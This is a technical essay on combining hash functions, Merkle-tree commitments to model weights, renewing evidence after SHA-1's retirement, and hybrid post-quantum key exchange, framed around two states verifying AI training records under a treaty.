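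This attack needs a chosen-prefix collision, in which the two colliding messages begin with different text that the attacker cannot freely choose. Finding one for MD5 alone takes 2^39 operations, and Bhargavan and Leurent could do it in an hour on a machine with 48 processor cores. For the old pair it would have taken about 2^77 operations. A connection that used the newer version with MD5 was therefore much easier to attack than one that used the older version with both functions. Many engineers had believed that collisions could not compromise these signatures, because each connection contains fresh random numbers. States designing an inspection protocol could easily make the same mistake.

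TLS 1.1 also had a weakness that no choice of hash functions could have prevented. At the end of the setup, each side sends a code that confirms the whole conversation, and TLS cut this code to 96 bits. Finding a collision in 96 bits takes only about 2^48 work. Bhargavan and Leurent found one in 20 days with four graphics processors.

TLS used the same two functions differently to derive its encryption keys. It split the shared secret into two halves, used one half as the key for a function built from MD5 and the other as the key for a function built from SHA-1, and XORed the results. *Hash Function Combiners in TLS and SSL* (Fischlin, Lehmann and Wagner, 2010) proves that the derived keys look random if either function's output does. SSL had instead fed the output of one function into the other, with the same key for both, and the paper shows that this method can fail even if both functions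 are secure. The two functions' keys have to be independent, as two keystreams do.

### Saving space with XOR

XOR would also shorten each record's hash from 64 bytes to 32, but the two-line proof no longer works for H₁(m) ⊕ H₂(m). Two records collide under the XOR whenever H₁(m) ⊕ H₁(m′) = H₂(m) ⊕ H₂(m′), which can happen without a collision in either function.

Leurent and Wang give an extreme example. Suppose H₂ computes H₁ and then XORs the result with a fixed constant. If H₁ is an excellent hash function, so is H₂. But the XOR of their outputs equals that constant for every record, so all records collide. Nobody would choose this pair by accident, but a rival state that proposes the second function after seeing the first might relate the two in a less obvious way.

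If the functions are unrelated, their XOR resists collision attacks well. Leurent and Wang cite a proof by Hoch and Shamir that no general attack on the XOR of two iterated n-bit functions finds collisions in fewer than about 2^(n/2) steps, even if their compression functions are easy to reverse. XOR is worse at resisting preimage attacks, in which the attacker looks for an input with a given hash. Such an attack takes 2^256 work for an ideal 256-bit function, and Leurent and Wang show that it always takes less for the XOR of two iterated functions.

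Both functions read the same message, so any change that steers H₁ also disturbs H₂. Leurent and Wang separate the two functions with what they call a switch. The attacker tracks several possible states of each function, including b₀ and b₁ for H₂. Using Joux's method, the attacker prepares 2^(n/2) pieces of message that all take H₁ from its current state to the same next state, then looks for two of them, M and M′, such that H₂ reaches the same state from b₀ after reading M′ as it does from b₁ after reading M. Replacing M with M′ then moves H₂ from the b₀ track to the b₁ track without affecting H₁.

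With about 2^(2t) switches, the attacker can bring H₁ to any of 2^t states and H₂ to any of 2^t other states, in any combination. Building the switches takes about 2^(2t + n/2) work. The attacker then picks a random final block, applies it to all these states, and checks whether any of the 2^(2t) combinations gives the target hash. The attacker must try about 2^(n−2t) blocks, and each takes 2^t work, for a total of 2^(n−t). The building and search steps take equal work when t = n/6, and the whole attack then takes about 2^(5n/6) work, or 2^213 for 256-bit functions.

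Bonnetain, Heim Boissier and colleagues (2024) have since reduced this to 2^(3n/5), about 2^154. Both attacks are purely theoretical because, in addition to the computation required, they need messages longer than SHA-256 accepts. Its limit is just under 2^55 blocks, while Leurent and Wang's attack needs about 2^85 and the newer one needs even more. The main argument against XOR for treaty records is that it comes with no guarantee if one function fails.

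### How short a combined hash can be

Boneh and Boyen (2006), in *On the impossibility of efficiently combining collision resistant hash functions*, showed that no combiner that calls each function once can keep the guarantee with a shorter output. Pietrzak, in *Non-trivial Black-Box Combiners for Collision-Resistant Hash-Functions Don't Exist*, extended the result to combiners that call the functions many times. In *Compression from Collisions, or why CRHF Combiners have a Long Output*, he extended it again to combiners that use random numbers and to a much wider range of security proofs. For two n-bit functions, the output of any efficient black-box combiner must have at least 2n − O(log n) bits.

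Comparing two probabilities gives a lower bound on the length of a combiner's output. Suppose H₁ and H₂ are random functions with n-bit outputs. An algorithm that calls one of them q times sees fewer than q²/2 pairs of inputs, so its chance of finding a collision is below q²/2^(n+1). If it calls each function q times, its chance of finding collisions in both is below the square of this, q⁴/2^(2n+2). Now take a combiner with an L-bit output. Two random inputs collide under it with probability about 2^−L, and its security proof must be able to turn that collision into one for H₁ and one for H₂. Random guessing would then find both collisions with probability about 2^−L, which cannot exceed q⁴/2^(2n+2), so L must be at least about 2n + 2 − 4 log₂ q. If n is 256 and the proof makes about a thousand calls to each function, the output needs at least about 474 bits, compared with 512 for plain concatenation.

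This simple version covers only proofs that use a single collision. Proofs that can use many collisions require the more elaborate argument in Pietrzak's 2008 paper. The bound is nearly exact, because a method by Canetti and colleagues shortens the output by a few bits. But the computing time doubles with each bit removed, so removing ten bits makes the function about a thousand times slower.

These results apply to proofs that assume only collision resistance, and stronger assumptions can get around them. In *Random Oracle Combiners*, Dodis, Ferguson and colleagues consider two parties who each trust only their own hash function, such as a software company and a customer whose national rules prescribe a different one. Their combiner is h₁(M, Z₁) ⊕ h₂(M, Z₂), where Z₁ and Z₂ are long random strings that anyone may know. Its output is as long as a single hash, and it is secure if one of the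 functions behaves like a random function, even if an adversary designed the other to exploit it.

The adversary must not know the random strings when designing the function, so the parties have to draw them afterwards. Each string must also be slightly longer than the message and come after it in the input. An iterated function that processes the string first compresses it into a short internal state, which the adversary can then include in the message to break the scheme. Dodis and colleagues prove that the combination of two iterated functions still resists collisions when the string comes at the end.

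For State A and State B, this would save 32 bytes per published record, which hardly justifies jointly drawing random strings longer than the records themselves. A short output is more useful where the hash is an input to a much slower calculation, as in some signature schemes.

### Several properties at once

Users expect more from a hash function than collision resistance. Key derivation, for example, needs an output that looks random to anyone without the key. Concatenation does not preserve this property, because if H₂ fails and produces a recognisable pattern, the pattern appears in half of every combined output. XOR with independent keys preserves it but does not guarantee collision resistance. Protocols such as TLS use hash functions for both purposes, and programmers often reuse code, so the same combined function may have to serve both.

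*Robust Multi-Property Combiners for Hash Functions* (Fischlin, Lehmann and Pietrzak, 2013) constructs a combiner that preserves several properties. It first concatenates the two hashes, H₁(m) ‖ H₂(m), then scrambles the result with a Feistel network, which repeatedly XORs one half of a string with a function of the other half. The first round XORs one half into the other. Each of the next two rounds applies both H₁ and H₂ to one half together with the round number, and XORs both results into the other half.

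Each round can be undone, so the scrambling never makes two different strings equal and cannot create new collisions. If the output of either function looks random, so does the XOR of the two. A theorem by Luby and Rackoff then implies that the scrambled string also looks random. The combiner preserves collision resistance, a weaker form of it, pseudorandomness (looking random to anyone without the key) and security as a message authentication code. Its output has 2n bits, which is about the minimum even for a combiner that preserves only collision resistance.

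For the combined function to also behave like an ideal random function whose inner workings are public, its output must be slightly longer. One-wayness requires additional random scrambling of the input to one of the functions, and the parties must fix the input length in advance.

Fischlin, Lehmann and Pietrzak also distinguish three levels of robustness. Suppose that H₁ resists collisions but its output doesn't look random, while H₂ has random-looking output but doesn't resist collisions. A weakly robust combiner guarantees neither property in this case, because it requires one function to have both. A mildly robust combiner guarantees both, because it only requires each property to hold for at least one function. A strongly robust combiner preserves any property that at least one function has, so it would still resist collisions if neither output looked random. All their constructions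 are strongly robust. This also helps when combining three or more functions, because a tree of strongly robust two-function combiners is itself strongly robust. The same is not true of mildly robust combiners.

State A and State B can probably do without such a general design by using concatenation for records and signatures, and XOR with separate keys for key derivation. But software must not confuse the two methods, and a single combiner that is safe for both uses would remove that risk.

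### Training logs and model weights

A model with about 550 billion parameters, stored in two bytes each, takes up 2^40 bytes, or one tebibyte (TiB). If State A published a single hash of this file, inspectors would have to read the whole file to check it. A Merkle tree lets them check a small part. State A cuts the file into 2^20 chunks of one mebibyte (MiB) each and hashes every chunk. It then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which halves their number. After 20 rounds of this, one hash is left, called the root, which State A publishes.

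To open one chunk, State A reveals the chunk and the 20 neighbouring hashes along the path up to the root. The inspectors recompute the path and compare the result with the published root. Chunks and pairs of hashes should carry different labels before hashing so that State A cannot pass off one as the other.

There are two obvious ways to use two hash functions. State A can build a separate tree with each function and publish both roots. Or it can build a joint tree in which every node holds both hashes, and apply both functions to the full contents of the two nodes below. For 256-bit functions the costs are almost the same:

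| | Two separate trees | One joint tree |
|---|---|---|
| Published value | 64 bytes | 64 bytes |
| Storage for all hashes | 128 MiB | 128 MiB |
| Path for one chunk | 1,280 bytes | 1,280 bytes |
| Data hashed above the chunks | 128 MiB | 256 MiB |
| To open a chunk falsely, State A needs | a collision in each function | one pair of inputs that collides under both |

The stored hashes amount to about 0.01% of the data. Almost all the computing time is spent hashing the chunks. At an assumed 1.5 billion bytes per second, one processor core takes about 12 minutes to hash the file with SHA-256, which many processors support in hardware. SHA3-256 takes about 46 minutes at an assumed 0.4 billion bytes per second. The chunks are independent, so 64 cores could do both in about a minute if the storage can deliver the data fast enough. The joint tree adds less than a second of work for one core. A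 training run that saves a thousand such files would need only about a thousand core-hours of hashing and 125 gibibytes of stored hashes.

The last row of the table shows the important difference. Suppose State A can open the same position in a joint tree to two different chunks. The two paths start differently but end in the same root, so at some point two different inputs must give the same node. That node contains both hashes, so these inputs collide under both H₁ and H₂.

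With separate trees, the same reasoning gives a collision in H₁ somewhere in the first tree and a collision in H₂ somewhere in the second. This still protects State B if either function is sound. But the two collisions can involve different inputs at different heights, so State A can attack the functions one at a time. Suppose that both functions have weakened and a chosen-prefix collision in each costs 2^60. State A has two different chunks, whose hashes it cannot choose, but it can choose the neighbouring hash in each tree to produce a collision one level up. This would cost about 2^61 in total, if the attack can make do with the 32 bytes of the neighbouring hash. State A could then no longer open the neighbouring chunk, but inspectors who sample only a few chunks would probably not ask for it. In a joint tree, Joux's method would still have to search the second function by brute force,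 at 2^128. (Joux leaves open whether an attacker could sometimes exploit weaknesses in both functions together.)

The joint tree is therefore the better default, but separate trees have practical advantages. Each state can check one tree with its own software and national hash standard. State B is the party that binding protects, so it could ignore the tree whose function it distrusts. Anyone who relies on both trees must check that State A opens the same chunk in each.

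Neither arrangement hides the unopened chunks. Every path gives State B the hashes of some neighbouring data, which State B could use to test guesses about that data, especially if the training log is repetitive. State A should therefore hash a commitment to each chunk instead of the chunk itself. Two Halevi–Micali commitments, one with each hash function, would work.

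## The retirement of SHA-1 and the renewal of old evidence

A second hash function matters only if the first one fails, and SHA-1 is the best-documented failure so far. NIST, the US agency that sets federal cryptography standards, specified it in 1995 and plans to finish withdrawing it by the end of 2030. State A and State B can use this history to estimate roughly how much warning they would get if the hash function used for their records began to weaken, and how long they might take to replace it.

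### From the first attack to removal

SHA-1 has a 160-bit output, so finding a collision by brute force takes about 2^80 computations. Wang, Yin and Yu (2005) showed how to do it in fewer than 2^69. Their method, differential cryptanalysis, follows a small difference between two messages through the 80 steps in which SHA-1 mixes each block into its internal state. Further differences in the message can cancel each disturbance within the next five steps. Attackers control the first 16 steps almost completely, because they choose the message, and can influence about eight more. After that they have to try many pairs of messages until the differences in one pair follow the planned path. The first of two consecutive blocks leaves a small difference in the internal state, and the second removes it.

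Nobody could perform 2^69 computations at the time. In *SHA-1 cracked*, a mailing-list message from the week of the announcement, Kaminsky (2005) told readers not to expect an example collision soon. In 2006, NIST encouraged a rapid move to SHA-2. It deprecated SHA-1 in 2011 and banned it for new signatures from the end of 2013.

*The first collision for full SHA-1* (Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues, 2017) reported the first actual collision, a pair of PDF files that show different images but have the same hash. Finding it took about 6,500 years of processor time and 100 years of graphics-processor time, spread over several data centres. Renting machines for the more expensive second block would have cost $560,000 at list price, or about $110,000 for someone willing to wait for cheap spare capacity.

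Three years later, Leurent and Peyrin computed the first chosen-prefix collision for SHA-1, which took 900 graphics processors two months. They used it to make two encryption keys, one in a victim's name and one in the attacker's, whose identity certificates had the same hash. A third party's signature certifying the attacker's key was therefore also valid for the key in the victim's name. A certificate authority that vouches for monitoring stations would be vulnerable to the same attack if it signed SHA-1 hashes.

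| Year | Event | SHA-1 computations | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | NIST specifies SHA-1 | 2^80 (brute force) | |
| 2005 | First attack on the full function | 2^69 | out of reach |
| 2013 | Marc Stevens improves the attack | 2^61 (estimate) | |
| 2017 | First collision | 2^63.1 | $110,000 to $560,000 for the second block |
| 2020 | First chosen-prefix collision | 2^63.4 | $75,000 paid, $45,000 with better planning and prices |
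| 2030 | NIST's deadline for removal | | |

SHA-1 lasted ten years before the first theoretical attack and another twelve before the first collision. If NIST meets its deadline, removing SHA-1 will take almost fourteen more. The period from the first attack to the deadline is about 25 years, as long as the working life of a test-ban monitoring station.

Despite twelve years of warning, many users waited for a demonstrated attack before they stopped using SHA-1. In October 2015, the industry body that sets rules for web certificates was considering a proposal to let companies issue SHA-1 certificates for longer. Researchers then found a collision in SHA-1's compression function, in ten days on 64 graphics processors, and estimated that a full collision would cost $75,000 to $120,000. According to Stevens and colleagues, the proposal was withdrawn almost immediately.

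Other users took longer. When Leurent and Peyrin published their attack, about 17% of servers for SSH, a protocol for remote logins, still used SHA-1 to sign the setup of a connection. Many time-stamping services apparently still supported it. NIST (2022) set the 2030 date for federal agencies. After that date, it will move any validated cryptographic product that still offers SHA-1 as an approved algorithm to a historical list. NIST also announced that it would remove SHA-1 from its hash standard, but it had not yet begun work on the new version.

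### Why Git could not simply switch

Git, the program most software developers use to track code changes, shows why removing SHA-1 is slow. It first appeared in April 2005, two months after news of the SHA-1 attack. Git names every file, directory and saved version by its SHA-1 hash. Each saved version, called a commit, contains the hash of its files and the hash of the commit before it, so the latest hash depends on the whole history. When developers sign a commit, they effectively sign only a SHA-1 hash.

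A new hash function changes all these names. Each commit contains the name of its predecessor, so converting a project means rewriting its history from the beginning. The old signatures aren't valid for the rewritten commits, and links in bug reports and documentation point to names that no longer exist. Much of the software around Git was also written for 20-byte hashes.

Git's developers therefore started with a stopgap, adding a library in 2017 that recognises files made with the known SHA-1 collision attacks. In October 2020 Git gained experimental support for projects that use SHA-256, but these could not exchange data with existing SHA-1 projects, so a developer who switched alone would have been cut off from everyone else.

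An inspection system could easily end up in the same position, with archives, sensors and two governments' software all built around one function. Algorithm agility is the ability to replace an algorithm without redesigning the system. For State A and State B, this mostly means labelling every hash with the function that produced it, leaving room for longer hashes, and agreeing in advance how to refer to old records. Their software must also refuse new records hashed with a retired function while still accepting old ones. NIST made this distinction in August 2015, when it told federal agencies to stop generating signatures and time stamps with SHA-1 but still allowed them to verify old signatures.

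### Which old records survive

Old signatures can remain acceptable because a collision attack helps only someone who has not yet published the hash. Suppose State A commits to every record with a single function H. Its cryptographers secretly learn to find collisions in 2033, academics publish the same attack in 2035, and the two states switch to a new function in 2037. In 2042, the inspectors ask to see records from all these years.

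State A fixed the hashes of 2027 to 2032 before it could find collisions, so it would need a second preimage to match a different record to any of them. That can be much harder than finding a collision. An MD5 collision takes only about 2^16 computations, but the best attack of 2009 for finding an input with a given MD5 hash took about 2^123, hardly better than the 2^128 of brute force. *Dual-Syncopation Meet-in-the-Middle Attacks* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) improves on that attack, but such attacks remain theoretical. Records from these six years are therefore still good evidence, even though H is broken.

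For the records of 2033 to 2037, however, State A could have prepared two versions of any of them, so a valid opening proves little. State B would have to rely on other evidence, such as power readings.

The known attacks leave random-looking data in such a pair. Leurent and Peyrin's collision takes up fewer than 640 bytes. A text log in a strict format may have no room for these bytes, but a file of model weights consists mostly of random-looking bytes. The order of the inputs also matters, because if the commitment were H(m ‖ r) instead of H(r ‖ m) and r could have any length, State A could present the extra bytes as its random string.

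State B's main problem is that it does not know about 2033. It knows only that the attack became public in 2035, so it has to choose an earlier date after which it stops trusting commitments under H. The developers of GnuPG, a program for encrypting and signing email, faced a similar choice. Leurent and Peyrin first discussed their attack with the developers in May 2019. That November, the developers released a version that rejects SHA-1 identity signatures created after January 19, 2019, but still accepts older ones.

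This rule works for GnuPG because the person who signs someone else's key has no reason to lie about the date. State A would have a reason, since it could claim that a commitment made in 2036 dates from 2030. State B can check the date against its own archive, but a court or another government would have to take State B's word for it, so the evidence needs to include an independent date.

In 1991 Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, then at the US telephone research company Bellcore, proposed a service that provides such dates. It receives the hash of a document, adds the time and a link to the previous requests, and signs the result as a receipt. Each receipt depends on the earlier ones, so the service cannot insert a backdated document without changing every later receipt. A company founded on this idea later published a summary hash in the *New York Times* every week, which made the chain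 very hard to rewrite. The two states could run such a chain together and give copies to other governments.

### Renewing a commitment

If the date is certain, a collision attack alone does not endanger a commitment made before the break. But cryptanalysts might later find a second-preimage attack, and the signatures on the time stamps may also fail. The states can guard against both problems by renewing the evidence while the old algorithms still hold. Haber and Stornetta described this method with Dave Bayer in the early 1990s.

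Suppose State A published c = H(r ‖ m) in 2027 and received a time stamp p for it. In 2034 the states decide to move to a new function G:

1. State A takes m and r from its archive and checks that they still give c.
2. It picks a new random string s, computes d = G(s ‖ r ‖ m ‖ c ‖ p), and publishes d.
3. The time-stamping service dates and signs d with a current signature algorithm.
4. At the inspection in 2042, State A reveals s, r and m. The inspectors recompute d and check that its time stamp is from before H failed. They then recompute c and check p, as they would have done in 2034.

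Suppose that H fails completely in 2036, so that State A can find a second preimage for any hash, and that State A wants to present a false record m* in 2042. If it used the true record for the 2034 renewal, it now needs a collision in G. If it used m* for the renewal, then m* must have matched c in 2034, when nobody could find such a record. Either way State A fails, provided that it committed honestly in 2027. H only has to remain secure until the renewal, after which security depends on G. The states can repeat the renewal as often as necessary.

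The new hash covers the old time stamp p for a similar reason. If the signature algorithm behind p fails in 2038, anyone can forge time stamps dated 2027, but d proves that p already existed in 2034.

State B learns nothing from the renewal, because d hides its contents just as c does. State B also cannot check until 2042 that State A renewed the right record. If State A used a different one, it will not be able to open both commitments consistently, and the agreement should treat this as seriously as a refusal to open the record.

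RFC 4998, a 2007 internet standard for preserving digital evidence, describes two kinds of renewal. If only the signature on a time stamp is ageing, a new time stamp on the old one is enough, and State B could add it without State A's help. If the hash function is ageing, someone has to read the original data and hash it again. A fresh time stamp on c alone would prove that c is old, but would not stop State A from opening it to a different record once H fails. The standard uses Merkle trees, so one new time stamp can cover a whole archive.

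Hashing even large model files takes little computing power. The practical difficulty is that State A must keep every record readable and be willing to renew it, even though it gains if old evidence decays. The agreement should therefore require renewal on a fixed schedule, say every five years. Without a schedule, a state that knows of a secret weakness might also hesitate to ask for early renewal, because the request would reveal what it knows.

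### When the break is secret

Renewal works only if it happens before the hash function is actually broken, not just before the break is published. Suppose State A secretly discovers a second-preimage attack on H in 2033. Before the renewal in 2034, it replaces an incriminating record from 2027 with a harmless one that has the same hash, and then renews the harmless one. In 2042 the inspectors find that both hashes match and both time stamps are genuine, so they cannot detect the forgery from these checks.

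A secret collision attack does less damage. It cannot compromise honest commitments made before 2033, but State A may have prepared two versions of each later record. At the next renewal, State A has to choose one, because the new hash will match only one. Renewal at least forces this choice before the inspectors pick their sample, but the chosen version keeps its original date.

States do keep such attacks secret. Around 2010, according to Ars Technica's *Recent advances push Big Tech closer to the Q-Day danger zone* (2026), espionage software called Flame spread through an Iranian government network with a forged Microsoft update certificate. The United States and Israel reportedly developed Flame. Stevens and colleagues write that the forgery used a chosen-prefix attack on MD5 that was secret at the time. Researchers had published MD5 collisions in 2004, and Microsoft should have stopped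 using the function, so Flame is not an example of a sudden secret break. It still shows that governments can develop such attacks in secret. Companies can also do this kind of work in secret. In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced weaknesses in some internet cryptography without publishing the methods.

Investigators exposed Flame's method with counter-cryptanalysis, a technique that needs only one of the two colliding messages. The known attacks use only a few patterns of differences between colliding blocks. For each pattern, a program can reconstruct the missing partner of a suspicious block and check whether the two would collide. The library in Git uses this technique and also detects Leurent and Peyrin's collision. Inspectors could run this test on every record State A opens, even many years after the commitment. The test might miss a collision attack based on a completely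 new idea.

Hashing with two functions from the start protects the evidence more reliably, because secretly breaking one is not enough to forge it and the states can replace the broken function whenever they find out. Suppose each function has a 1% chance of failing in any given year, and the states need five years to notice a failure and renew their records. With one function, every failure exposes the evidence for those five years, but with two, the evidence is exposed only if the second function also fails before the renewal. The chance of that is about 5% if the failures are independent.

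### SHA-2 and SHA-3 in late 2026

No published attack comes close to breaking the full version of SHA-256 or SHA3-256. Cryptanalysts measure progress by attacking versions with fewer steps, as they did with SHA-1. SHA-256 has 64 steps, and SHA-512, its larger variant, has 80.

The record for practical collisions on SHA-256 rose by four steps in the thirteen years to 2024, and by another four in the next two. A table in *Practical Collision on SHA-512* (Li, 2025) lists practical collisions for 27 steps of SHA-256 in 2011, 28 in 2013 and 31 in 2024. *Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reached 35 steps for both SHA-256 and SHA-512.

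The attacks require much more computation with each further step. *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up posted in June, estimates a feasible 2^58.1 computations for 36 steps of SHA-256 and an infeasible 2^104.3 for 38 steps. The method does not work for 39 steps of SHA-256, but it does for 39 steps of SHA-512, with 2^178 computations. No published collision attack covers the remaining 26 steps of SHA-256. By comparison, a theoretical attack broke the full SHA-1 ten years after NIST specified it, while SHA-256 has been a standard since 2002.

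Replacing an old record looks even harder. Guo and colleagues present the first attacks on 47 steps of SHA-256 and 51 steps of SHA-512 that find an input matching a given hash. The attacks cover one or two more steps than earlier ones, and they describe them as the first improvements to theoretical attacks of this kind in a decade. Such attacks cover more steps than the collision attacks but save little work compared with brute force. The previous best attack on SHA-256, which covered 45 steps, was less than twice as fast as brute force.

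SHA-3 has an even larger margin. It works in 24 rounds, each of which does much more than a step of SHA-256. In *Exploring SAT for Cryptanalysis*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2022) published collision attacks on six rounds, partly using quantum algorithms, and nobody seems to have reached more rounds since. Practical attacks that find an input for a given hash have reached only three rounds of the 256-bit version (Lin, He and Yu, 2025, *Transactions on Symmetric Cryptology*). SHA-3's designers, the Keccak Team, consider even 12 rounds comfortable. The published attacks support that view, though the designers have an interest in holding it.

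AI systems have also begun to find new attacks. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two found by its model Claude Mythos Preview, one on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and one on a shortened version of the AES cipher. Neither target is a hash function. The cryptographer Jean-Philippe Aumasson, who helped design the BLAKE hash functions, does not expect language models to find a practical collision in SHA-3 or BLAKE3. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (2026), he argues that these functions, unlike most public-key algorithms, have no neat mathematical structure for an attacker to exploit. Almost all attacks on them are forms of differential cryptanalysis, which requires many experiments and has already been explored thoroughly.

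The argument about structure is plausible and gives good reason to expect hash functions to outlast public-key algorithms. The claim that little remains to be found is less convincing after the SHA-2 results of 2026, which came from differential cryptanalysis. Li and colleagues used automated solvers to search for suitable patterns of differences, and AI systems could probably improve such searches without inventing a new kind of attack. Even so, extending the attacks from 38 steps to 64 would take far more than a repeat of this year's progress. For commitments made in 2027, SHA-256 together with SHA3-256 is a sensible choice, with the first renewal due in 2032 whether or not anyone has reported a problem.

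## Hybrid key exchange

State A can renew its commitments when a hash function weakens, but it cannot renew the encryption on traffic that a third state has already recorded. The two states therefore need to start with a key exchange that will stay secure.

A large quantum computer would break classical public-key algorithms such as Diffie-Hellman. Post-quantum algorithms are meant to resist quantum computers, but most are newer and less thoroughly studied. A hybrid scheme combines one of each, so an attacker has to break both. Cryptographers disagree about whether this is worth the added complexity, but most web browsers now use one.

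### Two secrets, one key

X25519, the usual classical component, is a version of Diffie-Hellman that uses an elliptic curve. Each side sends the other 32 bytes, and both compute the same 32-byte secret.

The post-quantum component is normally a key encapsulation mechanism, or KEM, which has three steps:

1. The recipient generates a key pair and sends the public key.
2. The sender uses the public key to produce a random secret and a ciphertext that conceals it, and sends the ciphertext.
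3. The recipient recovers the secret from the ciphertext with the secret key.

Diffie-Hellman fits the same pattern if aˣ is the public key, aʸ the ciphertext and aˣʸ the secret. *Hybrid Key Exchange in TLS 1.3* (Stebila, Fluhrer and Gueron) treats both components this way, so a hybrid needs no extra messages.

ML-KEM, which NIST standardised in 2024, hides the secret with small errors. A toy version works modulo 101. The recipient picks a small secret number, s = 3, and publishes a = 37 and t = 11, which is a·s plus an error of 1. To send one bit, the sender picks a small number, r = 2, and computes u = a·r + 1 = 75 and v = t·r − 1 = 21. To send a 1, the sender also adds 50 to v, making it 71. The recipient then computes v − s·u, which is 48 modulo 101. Because the errors are small, a result near 50 means 1 and a result near 0 means 0.

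Without the error in t, anyone could find s by division. The numbers here are also small enough that anyone could try every s. ML-KEM-768, the medium-sized version, uses a secret of 768 numbers arranged in three polynomials, and nobody knows an efficient way to find it. Because of this arrangement, the underlying problem involves module lattices, whose structure allows short keys and fast computation.

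Both sides now hold two secrets, k₁ and k₂. They join these end to end and put the result through a key derivation function, which turns secrets into encryption keys and is usually built from a hash function. Stebila and colleagues rely on a function whose output looks random if either input is secret and random. The two components must generate their keys independently, and each secret must have a fixed length. If the lengths varied, two different pairs of secrets could form the same string, and the time needed to hash a longer secret could reveal something about it. Attackers have exploited such timing differences in TLS.

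### Why XOR is not enough

Using k₁ ⊕ k₂ as the key would be simpler, and Harnik and colleagues combine two key exchanges this way. *KEM Combiners* (Giacon, Heuer and Poettering, 2018) proves that this combination is safe against an eavesdropper if either KEM is. It is not safe against an attacker who can submit altered ciphertexts.

Suppose State B's receiving system uses the same public keys for many connections. A third state has recorded the ciphertexts c₁* and c₂* from one of them and wants the key k₁* ⊕ k₂*. It can send other ciphertexts to the system and learn the resulting keys, perhaps from a careless log of failed connections. The system refuses to process the recorded pair again, so the attacker takes a new pair, c₁ and c₂, and mixes old and new:

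| Ciphertexts submitted | Key returned | Example |
|---|---|---|
| c₁* and c₂ | k₁* ⊕ k₂ | 1011 ⊕ 1000 = 0011 |
| c₁ and c₂* | k₁ ⊕ k₂* | 0011 ⊕ 0110 = 0101 |
| c₁ and c₂ | k₁ ⊕ k₂ | 0011 ⊕ 1000 = 1011 |

The attacker XORs the three answers. Each new key appears twice and cancels, which leaves k₁* ⊕ k₂*, or 1101 in the example. The attack works even if both KEMs are perfectly secure. *Hybrid Key Encapsulation Mechanisms and Authenticated Key Exchange* (Bindel, Brendel and colleagues, 2018) describes a version that needs only the first two queries, because an attacker who made the new ciphertexts already knows k₁ and k₂. The third query lets the attacker use a new pair from someone else's connection.

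Real systems rarely reveal keys so freely, but designers cannot foresee everything a system might leak over decades, so they aim for KEMs that withstand even this attacker.

Giacon and colleagues repair the combiner by including the ciphertexts in the derivation:

K = H(k₁ ‖ k₂ ‖ c₁ ‖ c₂)

If the attacker changes either ciphertext, the input to the hash function changes too, and the key returned to the attacker has no useful relation to the target key. The paper proves that the combination withstands active attacks if either KEM does, provided that H behaves like a random function.

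That condition can rule out simple designs. For example, a design might use k₁ ⊕ k₂ as the key of a function F and apply F to the ciphertexts. This is safe if F behaves like a random function in every respect, but not if its output merely looks random to anyone without the key. Giacon and colleagues construct a function of this weaker kind in which flipping a certain bit of the key has the same effect as flipping a certain bit of the ciphertext. An attacker who can flip both leaves the output unchanged and so obtains the target key.

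The function that joins the secrets is thus a separate component, and a hybrid normally has only one. Giacon and colleagues offer two ways to rely on it less. The design they prefer mixes the secrets with a block cipher such as AES before applying a hash function such as SHA-256, and it stays secure if one of the two falls short of ideal behaviour. Another design computes F(k₁, c) ⊕ F(k₂, c), where c stands for both ciphertexts. It requires only the weaker property of F but must process the ciphertexts twice.

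Bindel and colleagues XOR one part of each secret to form the key and use the remaining parts to compute an authentication code over both ciphertexts. The recipient rejects any ciphertext whose code is wrong, which prevents an attacker from mixing old and new ciphertexts. The code can be a provably secure one that needs a fresh key each time, because every exchange supplies that key. This combiner therefore adds no assumption to those behind the two KEMs.

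### X25519MLKEM768 and X-Wing

The most widely used hybrid is X25519MLKEM768. *Post-Quantum Traditional (PQ/T) Hybrid Key Agreement Mechanisms for TLS 1.3*, by Kwiatkowski, Kampanakis and colleagues, defines it and is published as the internet standard RFC 10024. The client, such as a web browser, sends a 1,184-byte ML-KEM public key and a 32-byte X25519 value. The server replies with a 1,088-byte ML-KEM ciphertext and its own 32-byte X25519 value. The two messages total 2,336 bytes, compared with 64 for X25519 alone.

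RFC 10024 puts the ML-KEM secret before the X25519 secret when the two sides join them, even though the hybrid's name lists X25519 first. It uses this order because NIST's rules allow two secrets in one key derivation if the first comes from an approved scheme, and US federal users also need a certified implementation of that scheme. The RFC's two other hybrids use NIST's own curves, so they put the classical secret first.

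TLS 1.3 makes the repair later, because the joined secret contains no ciphertexts. Both sides hash the transcript, which is all the messages they exchanged during the setup, and use this hash to derive the keys that encrypt the data, so an altered ciphertext produces different keys. In the mailing-list thread *TLS1.3 hybrid implementation*, Damodaran (2026) asked whether TLS would start putting ciphertexts into the combiner as well. Bas Westerbaan, who helped write RFC 10024, replied that it would not, because the transcript already covers them. Kwiatkowski and colleagues warn that the security analysis depends crucially on this transcript, so engineers who copy the method into another protocol cannot assume it is safe there.

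X-Wing is a hybrid of the same two components for use in any protocol. Barbosa, Connolly and colleagues, in *X-Wing*, compute the key with SHA3-256 from five items:

K = SHA3-256(label ‖ k_ML-KEM ‖ k_X25519 ‖ c_X25519 ‖ pk_X25519)

The label is a fixed six-byte string that marks the result as an X-Wing key. The last two items are the X25519 values that the sender and the recipient transmit. The recipient's value is included to make it harder to attack many users at once. The whole input is 134 bytes long and fits in one 136-byte SHA3-256 block, but it would fill nine blocks if it included the ML-KEM ciphertext.

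Leaving out a ciphertext is dangerous if an attacker can find a second ciphertext that gives the same secret. The attacker can then submit the second one with the other component's original ciphertext and receive the target key. ML-KEM prevents this, even if the attacker has broken its lattice problem. The sender hashes a random value m with the recipient's public key to get both the shared secret and all the random numbers for encrypting m. The recipient decrypts m, repeats the encryption and compares the result with the ciphertext that arrived. If they match, the recipient uses the secret derived from m; otherwise, the recipient uses a hash of the ciphertext and a private random value. In either case, two ciphertexts that give the same secret would require two inputs with the same hash. Barbosa and colleagues call this property ciphertext second-preimage resistance and prove that it holds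 even if the attacker knows the ML-KEM secret key.

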